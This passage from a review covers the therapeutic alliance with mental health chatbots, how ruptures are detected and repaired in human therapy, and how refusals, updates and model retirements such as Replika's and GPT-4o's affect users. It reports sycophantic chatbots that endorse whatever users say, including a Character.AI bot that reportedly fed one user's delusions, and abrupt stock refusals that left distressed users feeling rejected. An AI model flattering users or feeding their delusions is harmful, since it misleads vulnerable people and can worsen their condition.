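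Neither study shows that the alliance caused the improvement. Early recovery is an especially likely explanation for the Ash result. In the researchers' model, depression scores fell almost three points more in the first two weeks than in the next two, and users first rated the alliance after those first two weeks. High ratings may therefore reflect improvement that had already happened. Researchers could test this by adjusting for symptoms at the time of each rating, as Flückiger and Rubel's team did for human therapy. Other treatment may also have contributed, since 24% of Ash's users were in psychotherapy and 37% were taking psychiatric medication.

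Alliance ratings may also partly measure people's confidence in a program and its exercises rather than a relationship with it. In older work by Simon Goldberg's group, cited by Malouin-Lachance and colleagues, people's alliance with an unguided smartphone meditation app predicted how much they used it and how far their distress fell, even though the app does not converse with anyone.

### Woebot and Wysa

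Claims that chatbots match therapists are older than today's language models. Woebot and Wysa relied mainly on prewritten conversation paths and used software to sort what users typed into categories. In 2021 Alison Darcy, Woebot's founder, and her colleagues published a retrospective study of its users with "human-level bonds" in the title. Clare Beatty and colleagues reported something similar for Wysa in 2022. According to Malouin-Lachance and colleagues' summary of the Wysa study, users' first ratings of the bond on the WAI-SR were comparable to those in face-to-face CBT, and later ratings were higher. About 74% of participants kept using Wysa after the first rating. Those who left may have liked it less, and their absence would raise the later average.

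Hull and colleagues say that Ash scored higher than such rule-based chatbots. Yet the rule-based chatbots came surprisingly close to therapists' scores, given how little they grasped of what users wrote. Either users need very little from a chatbot to feel an alliance, or the questionnaire poorly distinguishes a limited helper from a capable one.

In a study by Liu and colleagues, also in the review, people who used a chatbot rated the alliance 0.83 standard deviations higher than people who read self-help material.

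In *The Digital Therapeutic Alliance With Mental Health Chatbots*, Xu, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked people to describe their relationship with a chatbot in their own words rather than rate it on a questionnaire. Twenty-six university students used Woebot and Wysa for two weeks each in 2022 and 2023, saved screenshots of moments that affected them, and gave weekly interviews. Eighteen described a bond or a "light bond" with at least one chatbot, and the other eight felt none with either. Students with low and high wellbeing both formed bonds.

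Xu and colleagues found that students' bonds with a chatbot depended largely on whether its manner suited them. Woebot started conversations, chose topics and made users pick from set replies, while Wysa mostly listened and let them type freely. Some students wanted to lead the conversation, and others wanted the chatbot to lead. It also mattered to them whether the chatbot seemed caring, gave advice that worked, spoke informally, and let them talk privately without being judged. This fits Bordin's view of the alliance, and it suggests that a chatbot's average score can hide strong reactions in both directions. However, the students had volunteered because they were interested in such chatbots, and they used each one for only two weeks.

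### What people write on Reddit

Most people who confide in a chatbot never fill in a questionnaire about it, but some write about it online. In *Like a Therapist, But Not*, Aghakhani and Rezapour (2026) collected 5,126 posts from 47 mental health communities on Reddit, published between November 2022 and August 2025. The writers described or asked about using AI for therapy or emotional support. Aghakhani and Rezapour then used language models to label each post for the writer's attitude toward the AI (positive, negative or neutral) and for Bordin's three components.

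The researchers measured the association between labels using Cramér's V, which is 0 when two sets of labels are unrelated and 1 when each label in one set always goes with the same label in the other. After they excluded neutral posts and posts that didn't mention the component in question, the association with positive or negative feeling was 0.93 for tasks, 0.79 for goals and only 0.12 for the bond.

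This pattern resembles the one in internet therapy, where Probst and colleagues found that tasks predicted outcomes better than the bond did. It also fits the posts about using AI for company, in which misaligned alliances were more common. Writers who described a strong bond but felt negative about the AI often reported dependence on it. One person wrote that a Character.AI chatbot fed their delusions during psychotic episodes, and that post was labeled "strong" for bond and "misaligned" for both tasks and goals.

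But the two labels overlap in meaning, which makes the figure of 0.93 less impressive. The task label depended on whether the AI was helping through meaningful therapeutic actions, so a writer who says that ChatGPT helped them calm down will usually count as both aligned on tasks and positive about the AI. Bordin defined agreement on tasks differently, as client and therapist accepting what each of them will do. The bond label depended on feelings instead of help, so it could differ more from the overall verdict.

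The bond result is also based on fewer posts, 855 compared with 2,414 for tasks, because 78.6% of all posts did not mention a bond. People who feel comfortable with a chatbot may not think it worth mentioning. The model that labelled the alliance also matched human labels imperfectly, scoring 0.78 for the bond, 0.71 for tasks and 0.64 for goals, where 1 means complete agreement.

Posts like these show what people praise and complain about when no researcher is prompting them. They can't show whether anyone's symptoms improved, as Aghakhani and Rezapour acknowledge, or how one person's relationship with a chatbot changes over time. The low figure for the bond doesn't show that warmth is unimportant, since a user who found a chatbot cold might have left before it could help.

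### Alliance or mirroring

Malouin-Lachance and colleagues think the idea of a digital therapeutic alliance is useful, and that such an alliance may reproduce some of what makes therapy work, including empathy, trust and collaboration. They keep Bordin's goals, tasks and bond, and add user engagement and the factors that help or hinder it. However, only 12 of their 28 studies concerned chatbots, and in some of the others people had already agreed on the goals with a human.

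Cadena, Walther and Brünahl (2026) object in *From Alliance to Nexus* that the ratings may record agreement when the user and the chatbot haven't agreed on anything. Suppose Nadia is afraid of meetings and tells a chatbot she wants to stop going. It praises her for setting boundaries and drafts an email to her manager. She can truthfully report that they share a goal and that she likes the plan, but the chatbot would have been just as supportive if she had said she wanted to speak at every meeting. A therapist might have asked whether avoiding meetings was making her fear worse.

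Cadena and colleagues propose the term "digital therapeutic nexus" for the relationship between a user and an AI system, and divide it into three levels:

- Informational: the system gives facts or instructions, much like a search engine, and does not respond to feelings.
- Supportive: it comforts the user, asks follow-up questions and makes general suggestions, but avoids confrontation.
- Transformational: it uses what it knows of the user's history, challenges the user when that is appropriate, and notices and repairs strains between them. The user, for their part, sometimes resists and negotiates.

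If a person can't sleep after a divorce, an informational system would give them a list of sleep advice, and a supportive one would offer sympathy and some general tips. A transformational system would ask about the divorce, earlier relationships and who is around to help, then work out a plan with the person. Cadena and colleagues consider the supportive level the most dangerous, because users may become attached to a system that endorses whatever they say.

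Cadena and colleagues would replace Bordin's terms below the transformational level, calling the bond "perceived alignment", agreement on goals "goal mirroring", and agreement on tasks "compliance-driven adaptation". Researchers would first classify a user's conversations over several sessions, and use an alliance questionnaire only if the conversations reached that top level.

We learn little from a sycophantic model's agreement, so Cadena and colleagues' central point is right. But they also hold that genuine agreement requires an earlier challenge or disagreement. That would rule out many ordinary alliances, since a client and therapist can settle on a sensible plan in their first session without disagreeing. Whether their agreement is genuine depends on whether the therapist would have objected to a bad plan.

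Researchers should also keep asking users of supportive chatbots to rate the alliance. In the Ash pilot, people who later improved rapidly had rated it at 52.8 after two weeks, compared with 42.3 for non-responders. The ratings therefore carried some information, whether or not "alliance" is the right name for it, and researchers need to keep collecting them to find out what they measure.

Mahat-Shamir, Payes and Kagan (2026), in *Perceived Support Is Not Psychological Change*, raise a related objection that better design might not answer. They think chatbots help mainly by "structured mirroring", which means restating a user's worries in clearer words. A woman distressed by her mother's decline might learn that she feels both concern for her mother and fear for herself. This can calm her and help her think. But they think lasting change often comes from meeting another person who sees what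 she can't see in herself, and that a chatbot has no point of view of its own. They accept that much human therapy also aims only to relieve symptoms, and they leave open whether chatbots could do more. An alliance questionnaire can't show whether a chatbot does more than mirror, because a user may feel equally well understood either way.

### Whether any chatbot reaches the third level

Cadena and colleagues say that current systems reach only the first two levels. Their paper came out in July 2026, but its main evidence is a 2024 comparison in which chatbots' written replies were more empathetic than therapists', while therapists asked more clarifying questions and explored more. Another paper from the same year reported that chatbots failed to ask about things like a person's history or suicidal thoughts. Developers have since replaced the models in these studies several times. Single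 replies also can't show whether a system remembers a user's history or repairs a strained relationship, and Cadena and colleagues' own method requires evidence from several sessions.

Ash meets some of the criteria. Hull and colleagues divided users' conversations into short segments and used software to identify the techniques in each. Ash helped users question their own thoughts in 45.5% of segments and pointed out patterns in 39.4%. Cadena and colleagues count questioning a client's thoughts as a form of challenge. In a separate test arranged by Ash's maker, a language model played vulnerable users in conversations of up to ten turns. These simulated users pressed Ash to confirm a harmful belief or approve a risky action, among other things. Ash scored 1.39, against a median of 4.48 for nine leading general-purpose models, where lower is safer. So Ash does not simply approve whatever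 a user says, at least in these simulations.

However, Ash offered validation in 97.1% of segments, and the ten kinds of technique the researchers identified did not include repairing a strained relationship. Ash may do this even though the software has no category for it, but nobody has shown that it does.

Cadena and colleagues also require a transformational system to work without human supervision. Therabot, as used in its trial, and Kai would fail this requirement however well they challenged their users. This is a strange condition for an alliance, because clients form alliances with trainee therapists, who work under supervision. Supervision affects who is responsible when something goes wrong, but it doesn't make the agreement between client and therapist less real.

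Without that condition, the claim that no system reaches the third level is plausible but unproven. To test it, researchers would have to apply the nexus checklist to months of conversations with current chatbots, looking especially at what happens after a user objects. The best chatbot would not necessarily have the highest alliance score, because in the experiment by Eder and colleagues, people trusted a model less when it disagreed with them. A chatbot that began to challenge its users might well be rated lower at first, and Cadena and colleagues worry that some users would leave.

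## How ruptures in human therapy are detected and repaired

A therapist who challenges a client risks annoying them, and a lot may depend on what the therapist does next. Psychotherapy researchers call the resulting strain in the alliance a rupture, and the steps that restore collaboration a repair. *Rupture in a Wicked and Wonderful World* (Muran, Eubanks and Wallner Samstag, 2022) follows Bordin in defining a rupture as a disagreement about goals or tasks or a deterioration in the bond. *Repairing Alliance Ruptures* (Safran, Muran and Eubanks-Carter, 2011) applies the term to dramatic breaks and also to tensions so slight that client and therapist are only vaguely aware of them.

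### Withdrawal and confrontation

In a confrontation rupture, one person moves against the other by criticising them, rejecting their suggestions or trying to control them. Any therapist would probably notice the rupture if Nadia said in her eighth session, "You give me homework because you don't know what else to do. It's been two months and I still can't open my mouth in a meeting."

In a withdrawal rupture, one person moves away from the other or from the work. Suppose instead that the therapist suggests Nadia make one comment at Monday's meeting. She thinks the idea is hopeless, but she smiles, says, "Sure, that makes sense," and starts a long story about a colleague's wedding. The session ends pleasantly, but she doesn't say anything at the meeting.

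Muran and colleagues explain the difference by the frequent conflict between the need to stay connected to other people and the need to assert oneself. When Nadia tells the story about the wedding, she keeps the peace but gives up what she wants. Her outburst about homework does the reverse. Therapists can also cause ruptures of either kind, for example by arguing back or retreating into abstract talk.

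Withdrawal is easy to miss because it looks like cooperation. Its signs include short answers, changing the subject, agreeing with everything and describing something painful in a cheerful voice, though each can be innocent. Safran and colleagues describe a depressed 26-year-old, Liz, whose therapy seemed to be going reasonably well. Her therapist's first clue was that he felt he had to keep asking concrete questions to keep things running smoothly. When he told her so, she replied that he was in charge: "You're the doctor." It turned out that she had been trying to work out what he wanted so that she wouldn't disappoint him.

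Compliance can raise a patient's alliance score. Muran (2019), in *Confessions of a New York rupture researcher*, recalls an early study in which patients who tended to be friendly and submissive reported better alliances at the start of treatment. He asks whether patients' ratings measure "alliance or compliance", a question close to Brenner's 1979 objection.

Trained observers also agree less on withdrawal than on confrontation. In *A topological data analysis method for revealing dynamic changes in psychotherapy microprocesses*, four coders rated sessions in 30-second intervals, and their agreement was 0.50 for withdrawal and 0.60 for confrontation, where 1 would be perfect. *Withdrawal ruptures in adolescents with borderline personality disorder psychotherapy* reports longer pauses in speech during withdrawal, so a written transcript may leave out some of the evidence.

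### Three ways to detect a rupture

The simplest way to detect a rupture is to ask the client and therapist. After a session, each rates on a questionnaire how much they experienced "any tension, any misunderstanding, conflict or disagreement" with the other, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (constantly). Researchers count anything above 1 as a rupture. Clients who report one also rate how fully it was resolved by the end of the session.

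Rubel, Zilcha-Mano and colleagues (2018), in *Session-to-Session Effects of Alliance Ruptures in Outpatient CBT*, collected reports from 1,210 patients and their 147 therapists after 38,994 sessions. Patients reported a rupture in 8.5% of sessions and therapists in 34.4%. About half the patients never reported one, whereas therapists reported at least one with 84% of their patients. Therapists may be too quick to suspect trouble, but patients may also be slow to notice it or reluctant to admit it, even on a form.

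In the second method, observers code recordings, most often with the Rupture Resolution Rating System (3RS). They divide a session into five-minute segments and check each for seven signs of withdrawal, seven of confrontation and ten repair strategies. They also rate how much the ruptures matter, from 1 (no rupture) to 5 (very significant). Iovoli, Baranowski and colleagues (2025), in *Interpersonal Problems and Their Impact on Alliance Ruptures in Psychotherapy*, trained four graduate students in three three-hour sessions. The students' agreement on whether a segment contained a rupture was 0.72. A textbook rupture scores 3 on the five-point scale, but Iovoli and colleagues counted anything rated 2 or higher, so how often researchers find ruptures depends partly on the threshold they set.

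Observers find many more ruptures than clients report. According to Muran, coders using the 3RS found withdrawal in every session and confrontation in 91%. If withdrawal occurs in every session, a therapist can't use its presence to identify which sessions went badly, so ratings of the ruptures' significance matter more than their number.

Observers and clients also seem to notice different things. Safran and colleagues describe a study of 151 sessions with five patients, in which observers using an older coding system found ruptures in 77% of sessions and patients reported them in 42%. The observers' and patients' reports were not significantly associated. If observers were simply more sensitive, they should have found ruptures more often in the sessions where patients reported them. Observers can't see what a client feels but hides, and they may count moments that neither client nor therapist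 experienced as a strain. Coding also takes at least an hour for each hour of therapy, so researchers usually code only a few sessions per client.

In the third method, researchers infer ruptures from drops in the alliance scores that clients give after each session. This takes little extra work because many clinics already collect the scores, but researchers disagree about how big a drop has to be. Some count any fall from the previous session, some require a full point on the scale, and others require a score well below the client's own average. In the studies Muran lists, between 25% and 68% of clients had a rupture by these measures, and between 15% and 81% had a drop followed by a recovery. The ranges are wide partly because the studies defined a drop differently, but also because they differed in treatment and in how often clients rated the alliance.

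Looking for drops in scores can miss a rupture that client and therapist repair before the session ends, because the client fills in the form afterwards. It also misses clients who are politely dissatisfied throughout therapy, because their scores stay steady. If Nadia complains about her homework and the therapist takes it well, an observer would notice the rupture and she would probably report it, but her alliance score might not change. If she instead tells the story about the wedding, perhaps only an observer would notice.

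### Repair, step by step

Muran and colleagues warn that repair is messier in practice than in any model. Their account and Safran and colleagues' advice suggest roughly the following steps, which Nadia's therapist might take the week after she said nothing at the meeting:

1. Notice. The therapist remembers how quickly Nadia agreed and changed the subject. Therapists can also treat their own boredom, wariness or irritation as a sign that something is wrong.
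2. Acknowledge. The therapist says, "I'm not sure you liked what I suggested last week."
3. Explore the client's experience. Nadia says it was fine and she was just busy. Clients often retreat at this point because they fear the therapist's reaction, so the therapist asks what it would be like to say she hadn't liked the idea. She admits that she thought it was ridiculous.
4. Own one's part. The therapist says, "I pushed that on you without asking if you were ready." Safran and colleagues advise therapists to accept responsibility for what they contributed and not to blame the client for misunderstanding.
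5. Renegotiate the task, or examine the need underneath the rupture.

The therapist can renegotiate in several ways. They might quietly replace the task with one Nadia accepts more readily, such as asking a colleague a question after the meeting. They might ask what got in her way and design a new task with her. Or they might explain better why speaking up should help, and she may then agree to the original task.

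They examine the need by talking about why it was so hard for her to object. When a client withdraws, the therapist tries to help them say more plainly what they want. When a client is confrontational, the therapist tries to get from the anger to the hurt or disappointment behind it. The therapist's main technique is metacommunication, or talking about the conversation while having it, as Liz's therapist did.

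Muran gives an example of both kinds of rupture. A patient arrived excited because the singer M.I.A. had raised her middle finger during the Super Bowl half-time show. Her therapist hadn't heard about it, and she told him he didn't care about the things that mattered to her. When he tried to understand, she cut him off, and after a silence he admitted he was hesitant to say anything. She then withdrew, afraid he would reject her for being angry. He acknowledged that he had disappointed her, asked about the fear, and later returned to the disappointment. She said he sometimes didn't take her seriously enough, and that she both wished and feared to be "an empowered woman".

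Many ruptures need much less than this. If a client has misheard something, the therapist can explain what they meant in a sentence or two.

The research behind these steps is thin. Muran and Safran based their model of exploring a rupture on 16 sessions from eight cases. Other groups found support for exploring ruptures or changing the task, but in even smaller samples. Muran says he has long regretted the lack of a large study to verify the model. The steps are a sensible guide, but nobody has shown that a repair needs all of them or that the order matters.

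### What to leave for a later session

Experienced therapists largely agree on what to do while a client is still upset. In *Clinical Consensus Strategies to Repair Ruptures in the Therapeutic Alliance* (Eubanks, Burckell and Goldfried, 2018), 69 therapists described ruptures from their practice and 177 others wrote how they would respond. The researchers identified the strategies in these responses, and 134 peer-nominated experts rated how effective each would be.

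The experts favoured validating the client's experience and exploring the rupture in the session where it happens. They generally thought it less effective at that point to try to change how the client deals with people, or to point out patterns in the client's behaviour, thoughts or emotions, though they rated both as effective in later sessions. So the therapist should tell Nadia that her annoyance makes sense and ask more about it, but wait before suggesting that she also hid her annoyance from her father. In the session after the rupture, Liz herself brought up her history with domineering men.

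The advice is plausible, since a client who has just complained could easily hear talk of a lifelong pattern as blame. It also fits Safran and colleagues' warning that frequently linking the therapy relationship to a patient's other relationships can do harm. The Norwegian trials found that discussing the transference helped some patients, but they did not test whether it helps during a rupture. The experts' agreement shows what good therapists believe, but because they were judging written situations, it does not show which responses helped clients.

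### Ruptures and outcome

Clients who have more ruptures tend to do somewhat worse. *Alliance Ruptures and Psychotherapy Outcomes* (Babl, Gómez Penedo and colleagues, 2026) combined studies that measured ruptures directly, with questionnaires or the 3RS, and found a correlation of −0.21 between ruptures and outcome. By the same calculation as for the alliance, about 43 of every 100 clients with more ruptures would be in the better half for outcome, compared with 57 of every 100 with fewer.

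That estimate comes from only four studies with 301 clients. Another 23 studies met the other criteria but didn't report the association. Twelve of the 18 correlations come from a single study of 44 young people with borderline personality disorder, so the average is probably less precise than its confidence interval suggests.

In that study, more numerous or intense ruptures in the third and ninth sessions went with less improvement in how patients rated their social lives, but in the fifteenth session, near the end of treatment, they went with more improvement (correlations of 0.30 for number and 0.24 for intensity). Perhaps patients who had become more confident with other people were also readier to disagree with their therapists. But with so few patients, the correlation for number is barely distinguishable from zero, and the correlation for intensity can't be distinguished from zero.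 More numerous or intense ruptures late in treatment still went with less improvement in borderline symptoms (correlations of −0.43 and −0.40). These results therefore don't show that late ruptures are good for clients.

Babl and colleagues also note that doing badly may cause clients to have more ruptures. Rubel and colleagues partly address this by comparing each patient's sessions with that patient's other sessions. After a session in which a patient reported a rupture, symptoms were slightly worse the next time (a standardised coefficient of 0.06) and the alliance was slightly weaker (−0.10), even after controlling for how the patient had been in the rupture session. Something else in the patient's week could still explain both the rupture and the worse symptoms.

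Rubel and colleagues also found some support for the first step of repair, noticing the rupture. The next alliance rating fell less when both the patient and therapist had noticed it than when only one had. But noticing it together didn't protect patients from the increase in symptoms.

### Whether repair, and training in it, helps

Clients tend to do better when ruptures are repaired. The 2019 chapter *Repairing Alliance Ruptures* combines 11 studies with 1,314 patients and reports a correlation of 0.29 between repair and good outcome, with a wide confidence interval of 0.10 to 0.47. Safran and colleagues' 2011 article of the same title found a correlation of 0.24, but from only three studies with 148 patients. Much less is known about younger clients, for whom *Alliance rupture–repair and treatment outcome in youth psychotherapy* (2025) found just six studies.

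The correlation doesn't show that repair caused the better outcomes. Many researchers define a repair as a drop in alliance scores followed by a recovery. Scores vary from week to week, so some will drop and recover even if the therapist does nothing. A client who starts to feel better may also rate the alliance higher, as Flückiger and Rubel's team found, and this would look like a repair.

Rubel and colleagues tested repair more directly and found no benefit. When patients rated a rupture as better resolved by the end of a session, their symptoms and alliance ratings were no better at the next session. Patients who gave higher average resolution ratings finished treatment with more symptoms. The researchers call a similar result in their session-by-session analysis counterintuitive and advise caution about it. Some patients may have said a rupture was resolved out of politeness, and some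 repairs may take longer than one session. The patients were in CBT, where repair serves mainly to help patients resume the exercises.

The most practical test of repair is whether training therapists in it improves their clients' outcomes. Across the six such studies combined in the 2019 chapter, the correlation between training and outcome was 0.11, which was not significant (p = 0.28). The confidence interval runs from −0.09 to 0.30, so training might have no effect or a worthwhile benefit. Safran and colleagues had earlier reported a correlation of 0.65, but that figure came from comparing clients before and after treatment, and most clients improve over time whoever treats them. When they compared trained therapists with control groups, the correlation fell to 0.15.

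Training seems to change sessions. In a trial by Muran's group, therapists became more affirming and less controlling after training, and patients expressed themselves more and appeased their therapists less. It is still uncertain whether these changes lead to better outcomes. The chapter found a stronger association with outcome in brief treatments, in training closer to CBT, and in samples with fewer personality disorders. The last result is awkward for Muran and Safran, who developed their training largely with patients who had personality disorders.

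### Whether a repaired rupture is better than none

Many therapists believe that a relationship that has survived a rupture is stronger than one that never had one. The idea has some appeal because a client who expects anger to end a relationship can learn otherwise only by getting angry and finding that the therapist stays. Muran and colleagues compare rupture and repair in therapy to what happens between mothers and infants, who are out of step as much as 70% of the time. They think the repairs make infants more resilient.

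Drug and Alcohol Findings' *Resolving therapist-client tensions may promote recovery* (2018) summarises the 11-study meta-analysis as raising the "intriguing possibility" that repaired ruptures help clients more than having no ruptures. It describes the comparison group as clients with either unresolved ruptures or none. The 2019 chapter describes the group as patients with unrepaired ruptures. If the chapter is right, the meta-analysis did not compare repaired ruptures with having none. Even if the group included both kinds of client, those with repaired ruptures could do better than its average just because clients with unresolved ruptures did so badly.

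Testing the claim requires comparing clients whose ruptures were repaired with clients who had no ruptures. Rubel and colleagues' results come closest to this comparison, and they suggest the opposite. Sessions with a rupture preceded slightly worse sessions, and better repair made no measurable difference. It is also hard to define who had no ruptures, because almost every session contains one by the 3RS's standard, and clients who report none on a questionnaire may have kept quiet.

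The claim may still be true of some clients, such as those who, like Liz, have never dared to object to anyone. Zilcha-Mano and Muran propose that therapists assess this at the first interview, then decide whether to make repair the main work of therapy, add it to another treatment, or leave it out. Nobody has yet tested the proposal. For clients in general, the evidence favours repairing a rupture over leaving it alone, but does not support provoking one.

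## Ruptures with chatbots: errors, refusals, updates and retirements

When Nadia objects to her homework, the therapist who set it can apologise, explain it better or change it. People who talk to chatbots often have no one who can do this. A chatbot may misread or forget what they wrote, refuse to go on, change its manner after an update, or be shut down. The company decides on refusals, updates and closures, and the chatbot can discuss those decisions but can't reverse them.

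### Misunderstanding and forgetting

A misunderstanding is the closest match to an ordinary rupture in therapy. Suppose Nadia tells a chatbot she wants to be "done with meetings" and it drafts her resignation letter. A therapist who had misunderstood her would probably see it in her face, but the chatbot has only what she types. *Can LLMs identify and repair ruptures?* (Lee, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on voice assistants and similar systems, whose users did much of the repair themselves by rewording their requests. When older therapy chatbots such as Woebot misunderstood a user, their scripted replies were obviously irrelevant. A language model can fluently answer something the user didn't mean, and the user may feel misread without knowing quite why.

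A client who has withdrawn usually comes back the following week, which gives the therapist a chance to notice the problem. But Nadia can close the conversation and start another, and then nobody has a reason to ask what went wrong.

Forgetting strains the bond more than the task. If a therapist forgot that Nadia had a sister, Nadia might conclude that the therapist had never been listening. That conclusion doesn't follow with a chatbot, which may have lost the detail because the conversation grew too long or a memory setting was off. Forgetting may also do less damage than a change in the chatbot's manner. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) cites research showing that when people judge whether someone is still the same person, changes in morality or personality matter more than changes in memory.

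### Refusals and crisis messages

A refusal resembles a withdrawal rupture in which the therapist, rather than the client, withdraws. For example, someone who has been confiding in a chatbot for an hour might mention suicide and receive a stock sentence and a hotline number. *Even GPT Can Reject Me*, a conceptual paper from 2025, calls the resulting distress "abrupt refusal secondary harm" and quotes people who felt they had to "fight with AI to get empathy". In *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), a clinician said that a bare crisis number could make people feel "the AI is hanging up on them". The clinicians in that study still favoured referral because they thought crisis support from a language model was riskier.

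Therapists also refer clients elsewhere, and clients sometimes feel rejected. But a therapist decides after listening to the client, can explain why, and often stays involved until someone else takes over, whereas a chatbot company writes its rules in advance for all users.

Wu (2026) reports in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* that in September 2025 the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the system could switch models mid-conversation when a topic became sensitive or emotional, regardless of which model the user had chosen. This is similar to a therapist handing a client over to a colleague mid-session when the client starts to cry.

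### Replika's 2023 update

In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, partly because minors could reach sexual content. Replika's maker, Luka, then removed erotic role play for users everywhere. Companions that had flirted with users the day before now answered, "let's change the subject". In late March, Luka let people who had joined before February go back to the earlier version.

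This change is more like a partner's sudden rejection than anything that normally happens in therapy. *New study finds users are marrying and having virtual children* (Petrova, 2025) describes a survey of 29 people in romantic relationships with Replika. One man compared the change to hearing "let's just be friends" from someone he loved. Yet many of the users blamed the developers and saw the chatbot as a fellow victim, and one spoke of needing to be there for her. In a rupture between people, the injured person is usually angry with the other. These users sided with their chatbots, which seems to have strengthened the bond but also meant they had nothing to repair with each other.

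De Freitas and colleagues examined whether such users were grieving or just annoyed at losing a feature. They asked 120 Replika users to imagine that various things would cease to exist, including their companion, a favourite app, a car and a pet. Participants rated their disappointment first, to make them less likely to express it in their ratings of mourning. On a 100-point scale, they expected to mourn Replika (64) more than a favourite brand (47) or any of the other products, but less than a pet (75). They expected to mourn Replika more than a favourite app even though they expected to be about as disappointed to lose either.

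These people came from Replika's own online communities and were predicting how they would feel. To see what happened after a real loss, the researchers used software to classify 12,793 Reddit posts from January and February 2023 by emotion. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day before the update to 141 after it, while positive posts rose from 24 to 60. The share of negative posts did not rise in the same weeks of 2022 or after another Replika update, so the removal very probably caused the change.

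The measures of grief were cruder. Two of the researchers read 100 posts that the software had labelled sad and found that 65 expressed sadness and 40 connected it to the loss of the companion. Posts that mentioned mental health problems increased from 4 to 63, a fivefold rise in their share but still under 1% of the total.

De Freitas and colleagues think the distress comes from "identity discontinuity", the sense that the companion is no longer the same one. They tested this by asking 320 users of companion apps to imagine an update. Those who imagined that their companion had turned cold scored 51 out of 100 for mourning, compared with 8 for those who imagined no change. The option to go back to the old version lowered the score to 39 for a cold companion but raised it to 16 for an unchanged one, perhaps because people wondered why they would need the option. Participants who felt that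 their companion's identity had changed also mourned more, but they answered both sets of questions on one page, which may make the link look stronger than it is.

Users can mourn after an update even when they think it made their companion more capable. In a final experiment with 302 users, some imagined that their companion could now talk to thousands more people at once and was "deeply in love" with over 600 of them. They agreed that it had become more capable, but scored 40 for mourning. Those whose companion had only become better at understanding language scored 21, and those with no update scored 14. Even 40 is below the middle of the scale, so the imagined update did not devastate most of them.

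De Freitas's group published newer results in *Nature Human Behaviour*, which Boles (2026) reports for Harvard in *Chatbot attachment issues*. The group compared 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after Replika's update and OpenAI's replacement of GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025. Negative posts rose from 13% to 38% on the Replika forums and from 20% to 33% on the ChatGPT forums. Among posts that expressed an attachment-related loss, about 20% for Replika and 15% for ChatGPT also mentioned mental health, in words such as "depressed" or "can't cope". Such words don't establish a diagnosis, and people who post on these forums are probably heavier users than most. But the results show that a general-purpose assistant can provoke the same kind of reaction as a companion app, though a weaker one.

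### The removal, return and retirement of GPT-4o

GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days when OpenAI removed it on 7 August 2025. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and OpenAI restored it as an option within days. In January 2026 the company gave about two weeks' notice before retiring the model from ChatGPT on 13 February.

OpenAI (2026) said it had brought GPT-4o back because some paying users needed more time to move their work and preferred its "conversational style and warmth". It said this feedback had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and that it had since given newer models more personality and let users adjust the models' warmth. Only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, according to OpenAI, but that could still be hundreds of thousands of people in a service with hundreds of millions of users. OpenAI retired GPT-5.1 on 11 March, according to its *Retiring GPT-4o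 and other ChatGPT models*, so anyone who had settled on that replacement lost it within four weeks.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts from the first protest. About 27% expressed attachment to the model, and 13% described relying on it for work or similar purposes. One person wrote of a companion, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Another wished for "a chance to say goodbye". Posts that used words like "forced" or "imposed", of which there were only 31, were much more likely to claim a right to choose (52% against 15%). Posts about losing choice were not significantly more likely to express grief. People therefore complained both that they had lost someone and that nobody had consulted them, and a warmer successor addresses only the loss.

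Wu's larger sample covers August 2025 to March 2026 and includes 22,879 posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o. Of these, 37% cited trust, emotional support or the continuity of the relationship, 31% its style or the quality of its replies, and 28% the lack of an equivalent. Wu used GPT-4o mini to sort the posts. Lai's sample came from just 381 accounts. Both samples include only people who used a campaign's hashtag, so they show why people protested but not how most users felt.

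The retirement came closer than any of the trials to testing whether attached users would refuse a replacement. Some did refuse, but perhaps because they found GPT-5 worse. The title of *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical comparison of GPT models, contradicts the common complaint that the successors had less empathy. *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT* (2026) describes other users who wrote instructions to steer an updated model back to its old behaviour, or took their companion to another company's service. Some were building their own versions, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*. These users seem attached to a character rather than to one model.

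### How these endings differ from the end of therapy

Therapist and client work toward a point where the client can manage alone and therapy can end. In the last sessions they usually review what has changed, talk about how it feels to stop, and plan for setbacks. Clients are often proud as well as sad. Companion apps have no such endpoint, and their users have no reason to prepare for one.

The nearest human equivalent to a model's retirement is a therapist leaving a clinic partway through a client's treatment. The client didn't cause the loss and can't prevent it. But the therapist can usually say goodbye in person and brief a successor. Unlike the therapist's client, users of a retired model may also wonder whether the company will bring it back if enough people complain.

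That uncertainty may make the loss harder. Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *"Death" of a Chatbot*, studied posts about endings in five Reddit communities devoted to relationships with AI. People who thought a change was reversible often got stuck repeatedly trying to fix their companion. This may not conflict with the finding that an option to go back reduces mourning, because having a button that restores the old version is different from hoping that some setting might. People who ended the relationship themselves showed more closure, but they had probably been readier to leave, so making the decision may not be what helped.

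### Whether models can repair a rupture

Lee and colleagues wrote 21 short conversations between a client and a chatbot, each with one or two signs of withdrawal or confrontation from the 3RS. Three models (ChatGPT 5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3) classified the rupture and wrote the next reply. Twenty-two therapists and trainees classified seven conversations each, described what they would do, and rated the models' replies.

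The models identified the broad type of rupture every time, while the experts matched the official answer in 73% of cases. This doesn't mean the models are better at noticing ruptures, because the conversations were adapted from the 3RS manual, and experts who knew that system did better than those who didn't (80% against 64%). Every conversation also contained a rupture, so nobody had to spot one in an ordinary chat. Some experts hesitated for good reason. One pointed out that short answers might signal disengagement or just be how a client always talks.

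The experts rated the models' replies 2.99 out of 5 on average. Several thought the replies were a reasonable first step, especially when they acknowledged the problem. The most common criticism was that they moved to solutions too quickly. Gemini proposed changing the task or goal in 11 of the 21 conversations, whereas the experts more often asked what the client was feeling or explained why they had suggested something. Others objected that the replies attributed feelings to the client that the client hadn't expressed, or sounded like a textbook. The experts didn't rate any human replies, so we don't know how a colleague's would have scored, and 17 of the 22 experts were already neutral or negative about AI in counselling.

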